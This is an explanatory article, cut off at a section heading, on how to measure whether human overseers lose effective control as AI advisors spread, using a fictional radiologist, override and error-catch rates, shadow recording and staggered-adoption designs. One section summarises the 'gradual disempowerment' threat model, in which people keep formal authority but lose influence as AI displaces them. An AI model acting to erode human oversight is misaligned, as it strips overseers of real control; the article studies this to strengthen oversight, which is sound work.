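# Measuring the erosion of human control as AI decision support spreads

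## What would it mean for people to lose control while still signing off decisions?

Hospitals, lenders, courts and public agencies now use AI advisors, which recommend decisions that a person may accept or reject. A radiologist gets a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer a credit recommendation, a judge a risk score. The person keeps the final say, and a good deal of AI law and policy relies on that. Critics doubt that the final say gives people as much control as it appears to. People who see thousands of mostly correct recommendations may stop examining them, and may in time lose the skill to do so, while still signing every decision. It is hard to find out whether this happens, because a sensible professional with a good tool also agrees with it most of the time.

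A fictional radiologist reads chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Her workplace is modelled on the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) describe in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. The AI processes every scan as it enters the queue. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top and displays a bright orange alert and the key image, with a heat map over the suspicious region. When it detects none, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. A resident may write a preliminary reading, but the radiologist does the final review and signs the report, and she is free to disagree with the AI's result either way.

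Suppose a clinician often rejected an AI system's alerts in her first year of using it, but three years later she hardly ever does. The drop alone doesn't show whether she has lost control over the diagnosis. She may have followed up her early rejections, found that the AI had usually been right, and adjusted, or she may have stopped looking closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues name the same two possible explanations, learning and automation bias, for changes of this kind. To tell them apart, we would need to know what she does when the AI is wrong.

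### The right to override and the ability to use it

An override is a final human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Formal authority is the right to override. Effective control is the ability and inclination to notice an error and change the outcome. The radiologist's effective control may shrink a great deal between her first and thousandth day with the AI, even though her formal authority stays the same and no document in the hospital changes.

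Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, roughly distinguishes formal authority from the ability to use it well. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives its wording as of 27 July 2026. One clause covers formal authority, requiring that the overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. Three others cover what she needs to use that authority well. She must be able to understand the system's limits and spot its malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment set the start at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and at 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI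 has been published*.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a more demanding account, with four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs causal power, meaning that her intervention changes something. She needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the case and the system to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. She needs self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task, and some jobs are too uneventful for any normal person to do this. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm. A right to override partly meets the first condition for the radiologist but doesn't help with the other three. Even with that right, an overseer may have no causal power, because some of her choices may be what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such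 as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that by default ignores what she does.

Organisations can erode these conditions without meaning to. Approving every decision is the strongest form of human control, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), but it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high enough, and an overseer who answers to a throughput target may harm her career each time she overrides the system. A clinician who must file a report only when she overrides has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the patient. The same work suggests asking for a documented reason whether she overrides or agrees. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer is in the loop on paper but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. It recommends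 testing whether reviewers can judge independently before anyone relies on their presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that someone who monitors a system from outside, with a real capacity to step in, may oversee it better than someone who perfunctorily approves each output.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective when it makes harms rarer and less severe. That is the right goal for oversight but a poor test of one person's control, because harms fall when the vendor improves the AI, whether or not a radiologist is looking at the scans. Her control depends on what she would do when the AI is wrong, and with a good AI those cases are rare. If she never overrides a system that errs once in fifty scans, she may have given up a lot of control, but a week of her signed reports would be hard to tell apart from those of a radiologist who never overrides a flawless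 system and has given up none.

Researchers can't observe a disposition directly, so they measure the behaviour it produces. Overrides are the easiest to count. Researchers have to infer deliberation, the independent examination a person gives a case, from evidence such as time spent, clicks, or whether she opened the full scan or only the preview. Error correction is whether she changes the outcome when the recommendation is wrong. It is the closest of the three to effective control, but usually the hardest to measure because someone first has to establish which recommendations were wrong.

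### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The radiologist's habits affect her patients, but some researchers see a much larger danger in the same pattern. The fullest statement of it is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people in order to run. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. Rulers rely on soldiers, who may refuse orders, and on officials, who use their judgement in applying laws. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI comes to do the work and the thinking more cheaply, these systems will need people less and have less reason to serve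 them. The paper points to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. All this could happen without any AI being hostile. A company that insists on strict human oversight loses ground to one that doesn't, governments worry about falling behind other governments, and those who gain economic power can use it to reshape politics and culture.

Each handover of decisions to AI can look beneficial, and many would be. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a world in which people grow richer, public services improve and crime falls, while the share of decisions that people shape keeps shrinking. These improvements make the shift harder to notice. Politicians in that world still nominally decide, but they ask AI systems what legislation to pass, how to write it and what the existing law is. Resisting any single handover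 means giving up a real gain, and perhaps losing out to a competitor who accepts it. Kulveit and colleagues think the sum of these steps could become effectively irreversible, because the people who might want to reverse it would no longer have the economic or political weight to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar end state, in which people keep formal authority but have lost effective influence.

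*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues also argue from incentives and historical analogy rather than from a measured trend. Even if the radiologist has stopped checking the orange alerts, it does not follow that voters are losing control of the state. Her case bears on one step in the argument, which is whether people who formally keep a decision still shape it once an AI advises them. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish AI that augments human abilities from AI that displaces human influence among their open research questions. The hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale, where it might be solvable.

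### Automation bias, deskilling and justified trust

Suppose the radiologist's control has in fact weakened. There are two main ways it could have happened, and they call for different evidence.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces the usual definition, by Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the marker is grey and she overlooks a clot she would otherwise have found. In a commission error, she follows a wrong recommendation, as when the alert is orange and she reports a clot that isn't there.

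A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. They gave attention the central role in explaining the bias. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about training, at least the kind that confronts people with the system's errors. The two positions are compatible if such training reduces the bias without removing it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the European law for focusing on providers, who must enable awareness of the bias, even though design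 and context are among its causes. A bright alert, a heat map and a queue of forty scans will still influence a radiologist who is aware of the risk.

Deskilling is a loss of ability to do a task without AI, caused by having used it. Delegating work takes away practice and, in the common account given by *Ontological deskilling*, the chances for repetition, correction and consolidation that maintain a skill. The word applies only to a skill the person once had. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes it from "never-skilling", where a trainee fails to develop an ability because the AI did the work that would have taught it, and from "mis-skilling", where someone absorbs the AI's mistakes as knowledge. The resident who writes the preliminary readings is more at risk of never-skilling than the radiologist who signs them. Trainees learn from difficult cases under supervision,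 and *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, a 2025 review by Natali and colleagues, warns that over-reliance on AI can reduce their exposure to those cases.

A radiologist with automation bias misses a clot she would have seen if she had looked properly, while a deskilled radiologist misses it even when she does look properly. Researchers could detect automation bias by giving radiologists a wrong AI recommendation, and deskilling by having them read scans without the AI.

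Justified trust can also produce a low number of overrides. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, makes the general point that deferring to an AI is not in itself a problem. Whether it is one depends on the basis for deferring. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, summarising earlier research, says that appropriate reliance requires people to understand what a system can and cannot do, which is different from trusting it more. Suppose a radiologist has learned that the AI is excellent on clear scans and unreliable on blurred ones. She accepts its output quickly on clear scans and goes through blurred ones image by image. She overrides the AI less often than before, and her average reading time has probably fallen too, but she still catches errors where they are likely.

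Loss of control is harder to judge when the AI is better than the doctor across the board. Complete deference could then mean that fewer clots are missed overall, but also that she catches none of the AI's mistakes. Patients would be better off on average, even though she would have lost control. Justified trust can also slowly undermine itself, because the clear scans she no longer studies helped keep her skilled at reading the blurred ones.

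### What would have happened without the AI

Suppose the hospital finds that, three years after the AI arrived, its radiologists spend less time on each scan and miss more small clots. Whether the AI caused this depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same radiologists over the same three years without the AI. The AI's effect is the difference between what did happen and that counterfactual, which nobody can observe.

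Comparing a department before and after it adopts AI shows the AI's effect only if nothing else important changed in the meantime, and in a working hospital something always does. Experienced radiologists retire and younger ones replace them. The mix of patients shifts, making the average scan harder or easier to read. Management sets a target for turnaround times. Any of these changes could shorten the time per scan or raise the number of missed clots, even if the AI had no effect. They could also hide a real effect, for instance if the hospital hired several very good radiologists in the same year. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the number of scans grew over the period and the AI platform's interface was improved several times. The rollout ran from August 2019 to July 2022, so the COVID-19 pandemic fell in the middle of it.

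The AI did not reach all eight care sites in that rollout at once. Researchers call this staggered adoption, meaning that different sites, teams or people start using the AI at different dates. The sites still waiting for the AI go through the same pandemic and much the same policy changes, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. If missed clots rise at every site, the cause is probably something other than the AI. If they rise only at sites using the AI, starting soon after it arrives at each one, the AI is much more likely to be the cause. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered rollout in this way in later work.

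A waiting site is a good comparison only if it and the sites that went first would have changed in the same way without the AI. Hospitals rarely choose the first sites at random. They may start where the queue is longest or where the radiologists are keenest on new software, and those sites might have changed differently anyway. Overrides are also harder to compare than reading times or missed clots, because a waiting site has no AI recommendations to override. Comparing overrides across the two groups requires first finding out what the AI would have recommended to the radiologists at waiting sites.

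## What do override rates, time spent and caught errors tell us?

At a site that already has the AI, the override rate depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how well the person checks it. Two other rates separate these influences. The error-catch rate, c, is the share of wrong recommendations that the person overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct recommendations that she overrides. If the AI is right in a proportion a of all cases, then

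override rate = (1 − a)c + af

Here (1 − a)c is the errors she catches and af is the good advice she rejects, both as shares of all cases.

Suppose the fictional radiologist reviews 1,000 results from an AI that is right 80% of the time. She catches 70% of its errors and rejects 10% of its correct results. She therefore overrides 140 of the 200 wrong results and 80 of the 800 correct ones, for an override rate of 22%. A year later, her rate has fallen to 16%. Any of three changes could have caused the fall.

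| | AI accuracy (a) | Error-catch rate (c) | False override rate (f) | Override rate | Uncaught errors, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 70% | 10% | 22% | 6% |
| The AI improves | 90% | 70% | 10% | 16% | 3% |
| She catches fewer errors | 80% | 40% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| She rejects less good advice | 80% | 70% | 2.5% | 16% | 6% |

The errors that get past her have halved if the AI has improved, but doubled if she is catching fewer of them. The hospital's override log looks the same in both cases, so the override rate alone cannot show erosion. Knowing the AI's accuracy as well would not be enough, because the last two rows have the same accuracy and override rate. A steady override rate does not rule out erosion either. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 70% and her error-catch rate to 50%, she would still override 22% of results, but uncaught errors would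 have risen from 6% of cases to 15%.

The same numbers show why a careful professional might override less as the AI gets better. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a correct result creates an error. With the improved AI, the radiologist corrects 70 errors per 1,000 cases but introduces 90, so the final diagnoses are slightly less accurate than the AI's alone, even though her checking hasn't changed. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she would have to reject fewer than about 8% of its correct results.

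### Ability to spot errors and readiness to reject

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's job using signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for how people pick out a signal against noise. Here c is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. Using both, we can separate how well someone tells wrong advice from right advice from how ready she is to reject advice at all. The ability is usually measured by d′ = z(c) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The radiologist starts with a d′ of about 1.8. If c falls to 40% and f stays at 10%, d′ drops to about 1.0, which means she has become worse at telling wrong advice from right. If f also falls, to 2%, d′ is still about 1.8, so she can tell them apart as well as before but has become more reluctant to reject advice.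 That reluctance might be sensible, depending on how accurate the AI is and how harmful a missed clot would be.

The error-catch rate, c, may also drop because the AI's errors become harder to detect. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that error detection depends on the detectability of the errors as well as the overseer's capability, among other things. Suppose half of the AI's 200 errors are obvious and half are subtle, and the radiologist catches 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, or 70% overall. If the vendor then releases a version that no longer makes the obvious errors, her error-catch rate falls to 45%, even though her ability and effort haven't changed.

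A single overall score can also hide the difference between c and f. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people use AI advice well. Explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If the AI is right more often than not, people can raise their overall score just by accepting its advice slightly more often, regardless of whether it is right.

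### A baseline from before the AI

Studies of staggered adoption normally compare each site with its own past, but there are no overrides to count before a site adopts the AI. The first month after adoption is a poor baseline because people are already reacting to the AI and still learning the software.

Shadow recording fills part of the gap. The hospital runs the AI and stores its recommendations without showing them to the clinicians making decisions, and researchers later compare the two. Hospitals usually do this for safety. *AI as an intervention* describes such "silent trials" as a way to see how a model behaves in a new setting without affecting care. In an NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the AI's output, and the evaluators reviewed it afterwards. These records could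 also serve as a baseline for research on human control.

When the AI's recommendations are hidden, researchers can measure how often a clinician's decisions differ from them, but these differences aren't overrides, because she hasn't seen any advice to reject. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. Without its advice, a radiologist is right in 70% of the cases it gets wrong and makes a mistake in 20% of the cases it gets right, so her decisions differ from its recommendations in 30% of all cases. When the hospital shows her the recommendations, she overrides 22%. She still catches 70% of the AI's errors, but her mistakes on the cases it gets right have fallen from 20% to 10%, so the whole drop from 30% to 22% is an improvement. To find erosion, researchers have to look only at the cases the AI got wrong and ask whether people do worse on them with the advice than without it.

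*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes this type of comparison using ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. Its estimates imply that seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by five to six percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about five when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so people's accuracy rose overall.

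Shadow recording has also run alongside live use. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that gave a tool called AI Consult to about half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each clinic. The tool reads what the clinician types and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can leave her decision unchanged. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently, without showing its signals. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red signal still standing, which it called the "left in red" rate. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so the warnings were hardly changing anything. Without the silent group for comparison, the same figure might have suggested that clinicians were weighing the warnings and rejecting many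 of them. Later the rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the signals and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

AI Consult also shows a limit of the method. The tool responds to what clinicians enter, so its output changes when they change how they work. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the silent group. Clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid the common mistakes, and by the end the tool was producing different recommendations for the two groups. This is less of a problem with chest scans, because the radiologist's opinion doesn't change the image the AI reads.

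Researchers can compare some outcomes before and after adoption without shadow recording. The most useful is the accuracy of final decisions, when someone can later establish what was correct. In Nairobi, independent physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written notes, so better note-taking may account for some of the difference.

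Cruder outcomes, such as overall diagnosis rates and mortality, are harder to interpret. At the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.11% of scans before the AI was introduced and 10.25% afterwards. The AI may have changed few diagnoses, or it may have added some and removed about as many. Mortality also barely changed, but many things besides one scan reading affect whether a patient dies.

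Appeals and corrections also exist in both periods, and they may be the only measures available in welfare offices or courts. A fall in appeals might mean better decisions, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that it might also mean people don't know how to appeal or are afraid to. The paper recommends also looking at how often appeals succeed, how long they take and whether a different person re-examines the case. Any of these outcomes can also improve just because the AI gets better.

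### Time, clicks and other traces of deliberation

Researchers use several measures from computer logs as proxies for deliberation, most often time to decision. In the radiology study, the measure that covers the years both before and after the AI was introduced is the time from the doctor's order to the diagnosis. It averages about 3.6 hours and includes any wait for the scanner and in the queue, so a radiologist who cut her reading time from ten minutes to five would shorten it by only about 2%. The AI vendor's logs record shorter intervals. The median time from opening a scan to starting the draft report is zero minutes, because radiologists often begin to dictate at once, and the median from draft to signature is 14.7 minutes. Neither interval isolates the time spent looking at images. In Nairobi, some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so their timestamps show when they typed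 rather than when they saw the patient.

Even an exact reading time would be ambiguous, because both justified trust and inattention shorten it. Long sessions are ambiguous too. In *Adoption Telemetry*, a proposal for measuring AI use from company logs, Young (2026) notes that people have long exchanges with a tool both when they work closely with it and when they struggle with it.

A person who hovers over an alert or clicks on it has probably noticed it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could see whether a radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's key image, and they divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did so. The group that hovered least, on 8% of positive alerts, and the group that hovered most, on 45%, both agreed with the AI on 81% of the scans it flagged. Agreement was highest, at 91%, in the group that hovered on 26%. The researchers suggest that the first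 group mostly bypassed the AI and relied on their own reading, while the heaviest users examined its evidence and found reasons to disagree. If so, the same level of agreement came from very different behaviour. The logs record every hover as lasting one minute, so they can't show how long anyone looked. Hovering suggests more engagement, but radiologists also finished reports faster when they hovered, in 30 minutes on average rather than 52, which suggests less. The median saving was only 1.4 minutes.

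The records a person opens show what she could have read, but not whether she read it or learned the same thing from a colleague. Edits don't reliably show how carefully a clinician checked an AI's draft. She may read it line by line and change nothing because she finds nothing wrong, or she may tidy the wording and overlook a wrong dose.

New software can change all of these measures without changing how people think. If an update puts recent test results on the opening screen, clinicians will open fewer records and know just as much. A preview that opens by itself makes hovering unnecessary, and a template that fills in standard phrases reduces typing time and edits. Penda reworked AI Consult during the first month because its responses were reaching clinicians too late, and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It also adjusted the alerts, coached the clinicians and showed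 each of them how their left-in-red rate compared with their colleagues'. The later fall in that rate came from some combination of these changes.

Young warns that people who know they are being measured can act to improve their scores, for instance by using a tool without relying on it. A reviewer with a minimum reading time can leave the file open without reading it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends that organisations record rejection rates, reasons for rejection and review times, but interpret them alongside a qualitative review of actual cases. These measures are most useful for choosing which cases to review. If reading times drop at one site with no change in software or case mix, someone should check whether missed errors have risen there.

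### Dismissing an alert and rejecting advice on a case

Much of the published research on override rates is about prescribing software that interrupts doctors with warnings, for example that two drugs may interact. These warnings are narrower than AI advice on a whole case, and doctors dismiss most of them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combined 16 articles and put the override rate at 90%, with a confidence interval of 85% to 95%. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

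These figures don't show that doctors are in firm control of their AI advisors. An interrupting alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug, and she can dismiss it with one click and carry on with her plan. To reject an AI's reading of a scan, a radiologist has to enter a different diagnosis and sign it. Doctors who act out of habit and have stopped paying attention therefore dismiss more alerts but override fewer AI diagnoses.

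A very high override rate can also be correct. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 medication alerts and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant, so a perfect doctor would have overridden the other 92.7%. The reviewers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often override, so the share of useful alerts overall was probably higher. Studies vary widely in how often they judge overrides appropriate. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found studies that judged from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues report inappropriate overrides from 3.2% to over 90%, and add that doctors most often gave a reason like "will monitor", which reveals little about whether they were tired of alerts.

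How to interpret an override rate also depends on how much effort an override takes. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors had to contact a pharmacist for a password before they could proceed. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, but each override followed a conversation about the risk. In a hospital with an "ignore" button, the same percentage might include many alerts that nobody read.

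Researchers must also decide which recommendations to include in the denominator of an override rate. The radiologists rejected 15.9% of the AI's positive findings, but when scans on which the AI found nothing are included, they disagreed with it on 3.3% of all scans. Comparing one hospital's 15.9% with another's 3.3% would therefore suggest a large difference in override rates even if radiologists at both hospitals disagreed with the AI equally often.

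### What the person thought before the advice

When a radiologist agrees with the AI, she may have followed it or reached the same answer by herself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this objection to measuring reliance by how often people accept advice. Experimenters usually address it by asking people for a decision before the advice and again after it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, of which 20 used this design.

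When people answer both before and after seeing the AI's advice, the simplest measure is the switch fraction, how often they change to the AI's answer when their first answer was different. For numerical judgements, researchers use the weight of advice, (final − initial) / (advice − initial). If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, sees the AI's estimate of 20% and settles on 14%, the weight of advice is 0.4. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

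Measures of appropriate reliance do. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. If the AI is right, she can switch to it, which is correct AI reliance, or keep her wrong answer, which is incorrect self-reliance. If she is right, she can keep her answer, which is correct self-reliance, or abandon it, which is over-reliance. Two ratios follow, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

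relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

A study needs to measure both relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, because a person who never changes her mind scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets were closer to this than to blind deference. When they disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. But most research of this kind is a weak guide to how a specialist behaves in her third year with a tool, because 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

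Recording an initial decision helps to separate automation bias from deskilling. If people rarely abandon an answer that the AI shares, the error-catch rate is roughly how often the person is right before any advice, on the cases the AI gets wrong, multiplied by her relative self-reliance. The radiologist's 70% could be 87.5% × 80%. If it fell to 40%, she might now be right on only 50% of those cases before advice, while still standing by her correct answers 80% of the time. That would point to deskilling, though she may also have put less effort into her first answer because she knew the AI's advice was coming. Or she might still be right on 87.5% of those cases but now stand by her correct answers only 46% of the time. That would be automation bias, which practice in reading scans would do little to fix.

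Initial decisions are rarely recorded outside experiments, including in working hospitals. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers have the person's own prediction from before she consults the AI, which lets them compare her results with the best possible combination of her prediction and the AI's. In the radiology study, alerts almost always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so she may well have started to form a view, but the data include no record of it. A hospital could require her to record a decision before it shows her the AI's result, but that would make her think independently and so change the behaviour researchers want to observe. Asking for an initial decision on a small random sample of cases would affect her behaviour less.

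### The minimum record

To measure eroding control, a study needs at least the following for each case.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation | Nobody can identify an override |
| The model version | An improved AI looks like a less attentive person |
| Whether the person was shown it | A hidden or unseen recommendation looks like a rejected one |
| Her initial and final decisions | Independent agreement looks like deference |
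| Timestamps for each step | Nobody can tell whether she decided before or after the advice |
| The truth, once someone establishes it | Nobody can calculate the error-catch rate |

Organisations often hold the data for several of these measures in separate systems. Young notes that someone can recognise an override only by connecting a later human action to an earlier AI output, and that working systems frequently don't record the connection. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to extract diagnoses from the text of radiology reports and match names across four sets of records, in which 843 radiologists appeared under 889 combinations of name and identifier.

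The correct answer is usually the hardest item to get. When two physicians rated the same Nairobi visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the radiology study, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Doctors had ordered those scans for a reason, so they reveal the correct answer far more often for some kinds of case than for others. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know the correct answer before the reviewer sees the case.

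## How can staggered adoption show what AI advice changed?

Both before and after a site adopts an AI advisor, researchers can measure what share of the mistakes in incoming case files staff catch. At a fictional benefits agency, caseworkers check claims for problems such as a wrong income figure or a missing rent receipt. Auditors later review a random sample of files in full, so the agency knows how many mistakes those files contained and how many its caseworkers caught. The agency then adopts an AI advisor that recommends approving or refusing each claim. The share of mistakes caught is not the error-catch rate, because the mistakes are in the applicants' files rather than in the AI's advice.

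### Two sites and two years

Suppose two of the agency's sites each catch 70% of mistakes in year 1. The early site then adopts the AI and catches 65% in year 2, while the late site, still without it, stays at 70%. Difference-in-differences takes the change at the early site and subtracts the change at the late site:

(65 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −5 percentage points

If the late site had also dropped to 65%, perhaps because a new form confused applicants everywhere, the estimate would be zero. The sites don't have to start at the same level, because the calculation uses only the changes. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, a guide for practitioners, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) treat this comparison of two groups over two periods as the building block of all more complicated designs, and trace the method back to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s.

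The −5 is the effect of the AI only if two assumptions hold. Write Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) for the shares a site would catch in years 1 and 2 if it never got the AI. Parallel trends means that, without the AI, the early site would have changed by as much as the late site did:

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | early site] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | late site]

Nobody can check this directly, because the early site did get the AI. No anticipation means that the AI had no effect on the early site before it arrived. If Y₁(1) is the share the site catches in year 1 when it is due to adopt in year 2, then

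Y₁(1) = Y₁(0)

Under these assumptions, the early site's change is the effect of the AI plus whatever would have happened anyway. The late site's change is only what would have happened anyway, so subtracting it from the early site's change leaves the effect of the AI.

Caseworkers who know that an AI will soon be reading their files might start to check them less closely before it arrives. If this anticipation had already lowered the early site's share from 70% to 68% in year 1, the calculation would give −3 instead of −5, because the baseline would already include part of the harm. When an announcement changes behaviour, Baker and colleagues date the start of the treatment from the announcement. Even then, the method measures the effect only at the sites that adopted, and the effect at other sites may be different if the keenest managers volunteered first.

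### An effect for each cohort in each year

Most rollouts involve more than two sites and last longer than two years. A cohort is the set of sites that adopt in the same year. For the cohort that adopts in year g, the effect in year t is

ATT(g,t) = E[Y_t(g) − Y_t(∞) | G = g]

Here G is a site's adoption year, Y_t(g) is the share it catches in year t if it adopts in year g, and Y_t(∞) is the share it would catch if it never adopted. ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". Callaway and Sant'Anna built their method on these cohort-time effects in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018). To estimate one of them, researchers compare the cohort with the sites that still have no AI in year t, and measure both from the last year before the cohort adopted:

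estimate of ATT(g,t) = (cohort's change from year g − 1 to year t) − (waiting sites' change over the same years)

Parallel trends now has to hold between each cohort and the sites it is compared with. For each year t from adoption onwards,

E[Y_t(∞) − Y_{t−1}(∞) | G = g] = E[Y_t(∞) − Y_{t−1}(∞) | G > t]

No anticipation becomes E[Y_t(g) | G = g] = E[Y_t(∞) | G = g] for every year before g.

In year 3, the agency's late site adopts the AI too. Without the AI, both sites would have stayed at 70%.

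| Share of mistakes caught | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early site (adopts in year 2) | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| Late site (adopts in year 3) | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Effect at the early site | – | −5 | −20 |
| Effect at the late site | – | – | −5 |

We know the effect is −20 only because the example stipulates what would have happened without the AI. The agency could not estimate it from these two sites, since both have adopted the AI by year 3. *Estimating Treatment Effects Under Bounded Heterogeneity* (2025) describes this as a general problem of staggered designs, in which no untreated sites remain to serve as controls for the later effects. If the agency has a third site that never adopts and stays at 70%, it can estimate all three effects. The early site's effect in year 3, for example, is (50 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −20.

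The last sites to adopt are the most valuable for studying slow erosion because they can serve as controls the longest. An agency that rushes to finish its rollout can no longer measure long-run harm. Estimates also become less precise as the number of controls falls, even before none are left. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, simulated a healthcare rollout in which every clinic eventually joined. Their estimates for the first cohort were more precise in its first year than in its second, when fewer clinics were still waiting to join.

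### Lining up the effects by time since adoption

An event study arranges the effects by how long each site has had the AI, rather than by calendar year. The effect ℓ years after adoption is an average over cohorts:

effect at ℓ = Σ_g (cohort g's share of the sites observed ℓ years after adoption) × ATT(g, g + ℓ)

In the example, the effect in the year of adoption (ℓ = 0) is −5, the average of −5 and −5, and the effect one year later is −20. Researchers usually present an event study as a graph, with estimates for the years before adoption on the left. Those estimates should be close to zero if the assumptions hold.

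This is the natural way to display slow erosion. If new software disrupts work for a few months, the line will drop at adoption and then recover. If staff gradually stop checking, it will start near zero and keep falling. An overall average can't distinguish these patterns. The three effects in the example average −10, as they would if every site had lost ten points at once and then stabilised.

Different sites contribute to different points on the line, though, because recent adopters haven't had the AI for long. Suppose the early sites lose 2 points in their first year and 6 in their second, and an equal number of late sites lose 10 points in their first year, when their data end. The event study shows −6 in both years, so the harm appears to have levelled off even though it tripled at the only sites with two years of data. Researchers can avoid this by plotting only the cohorts they observe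 for the whole period, but this leaves them with fewer sites.

### How the older regression turns a harm into a gain

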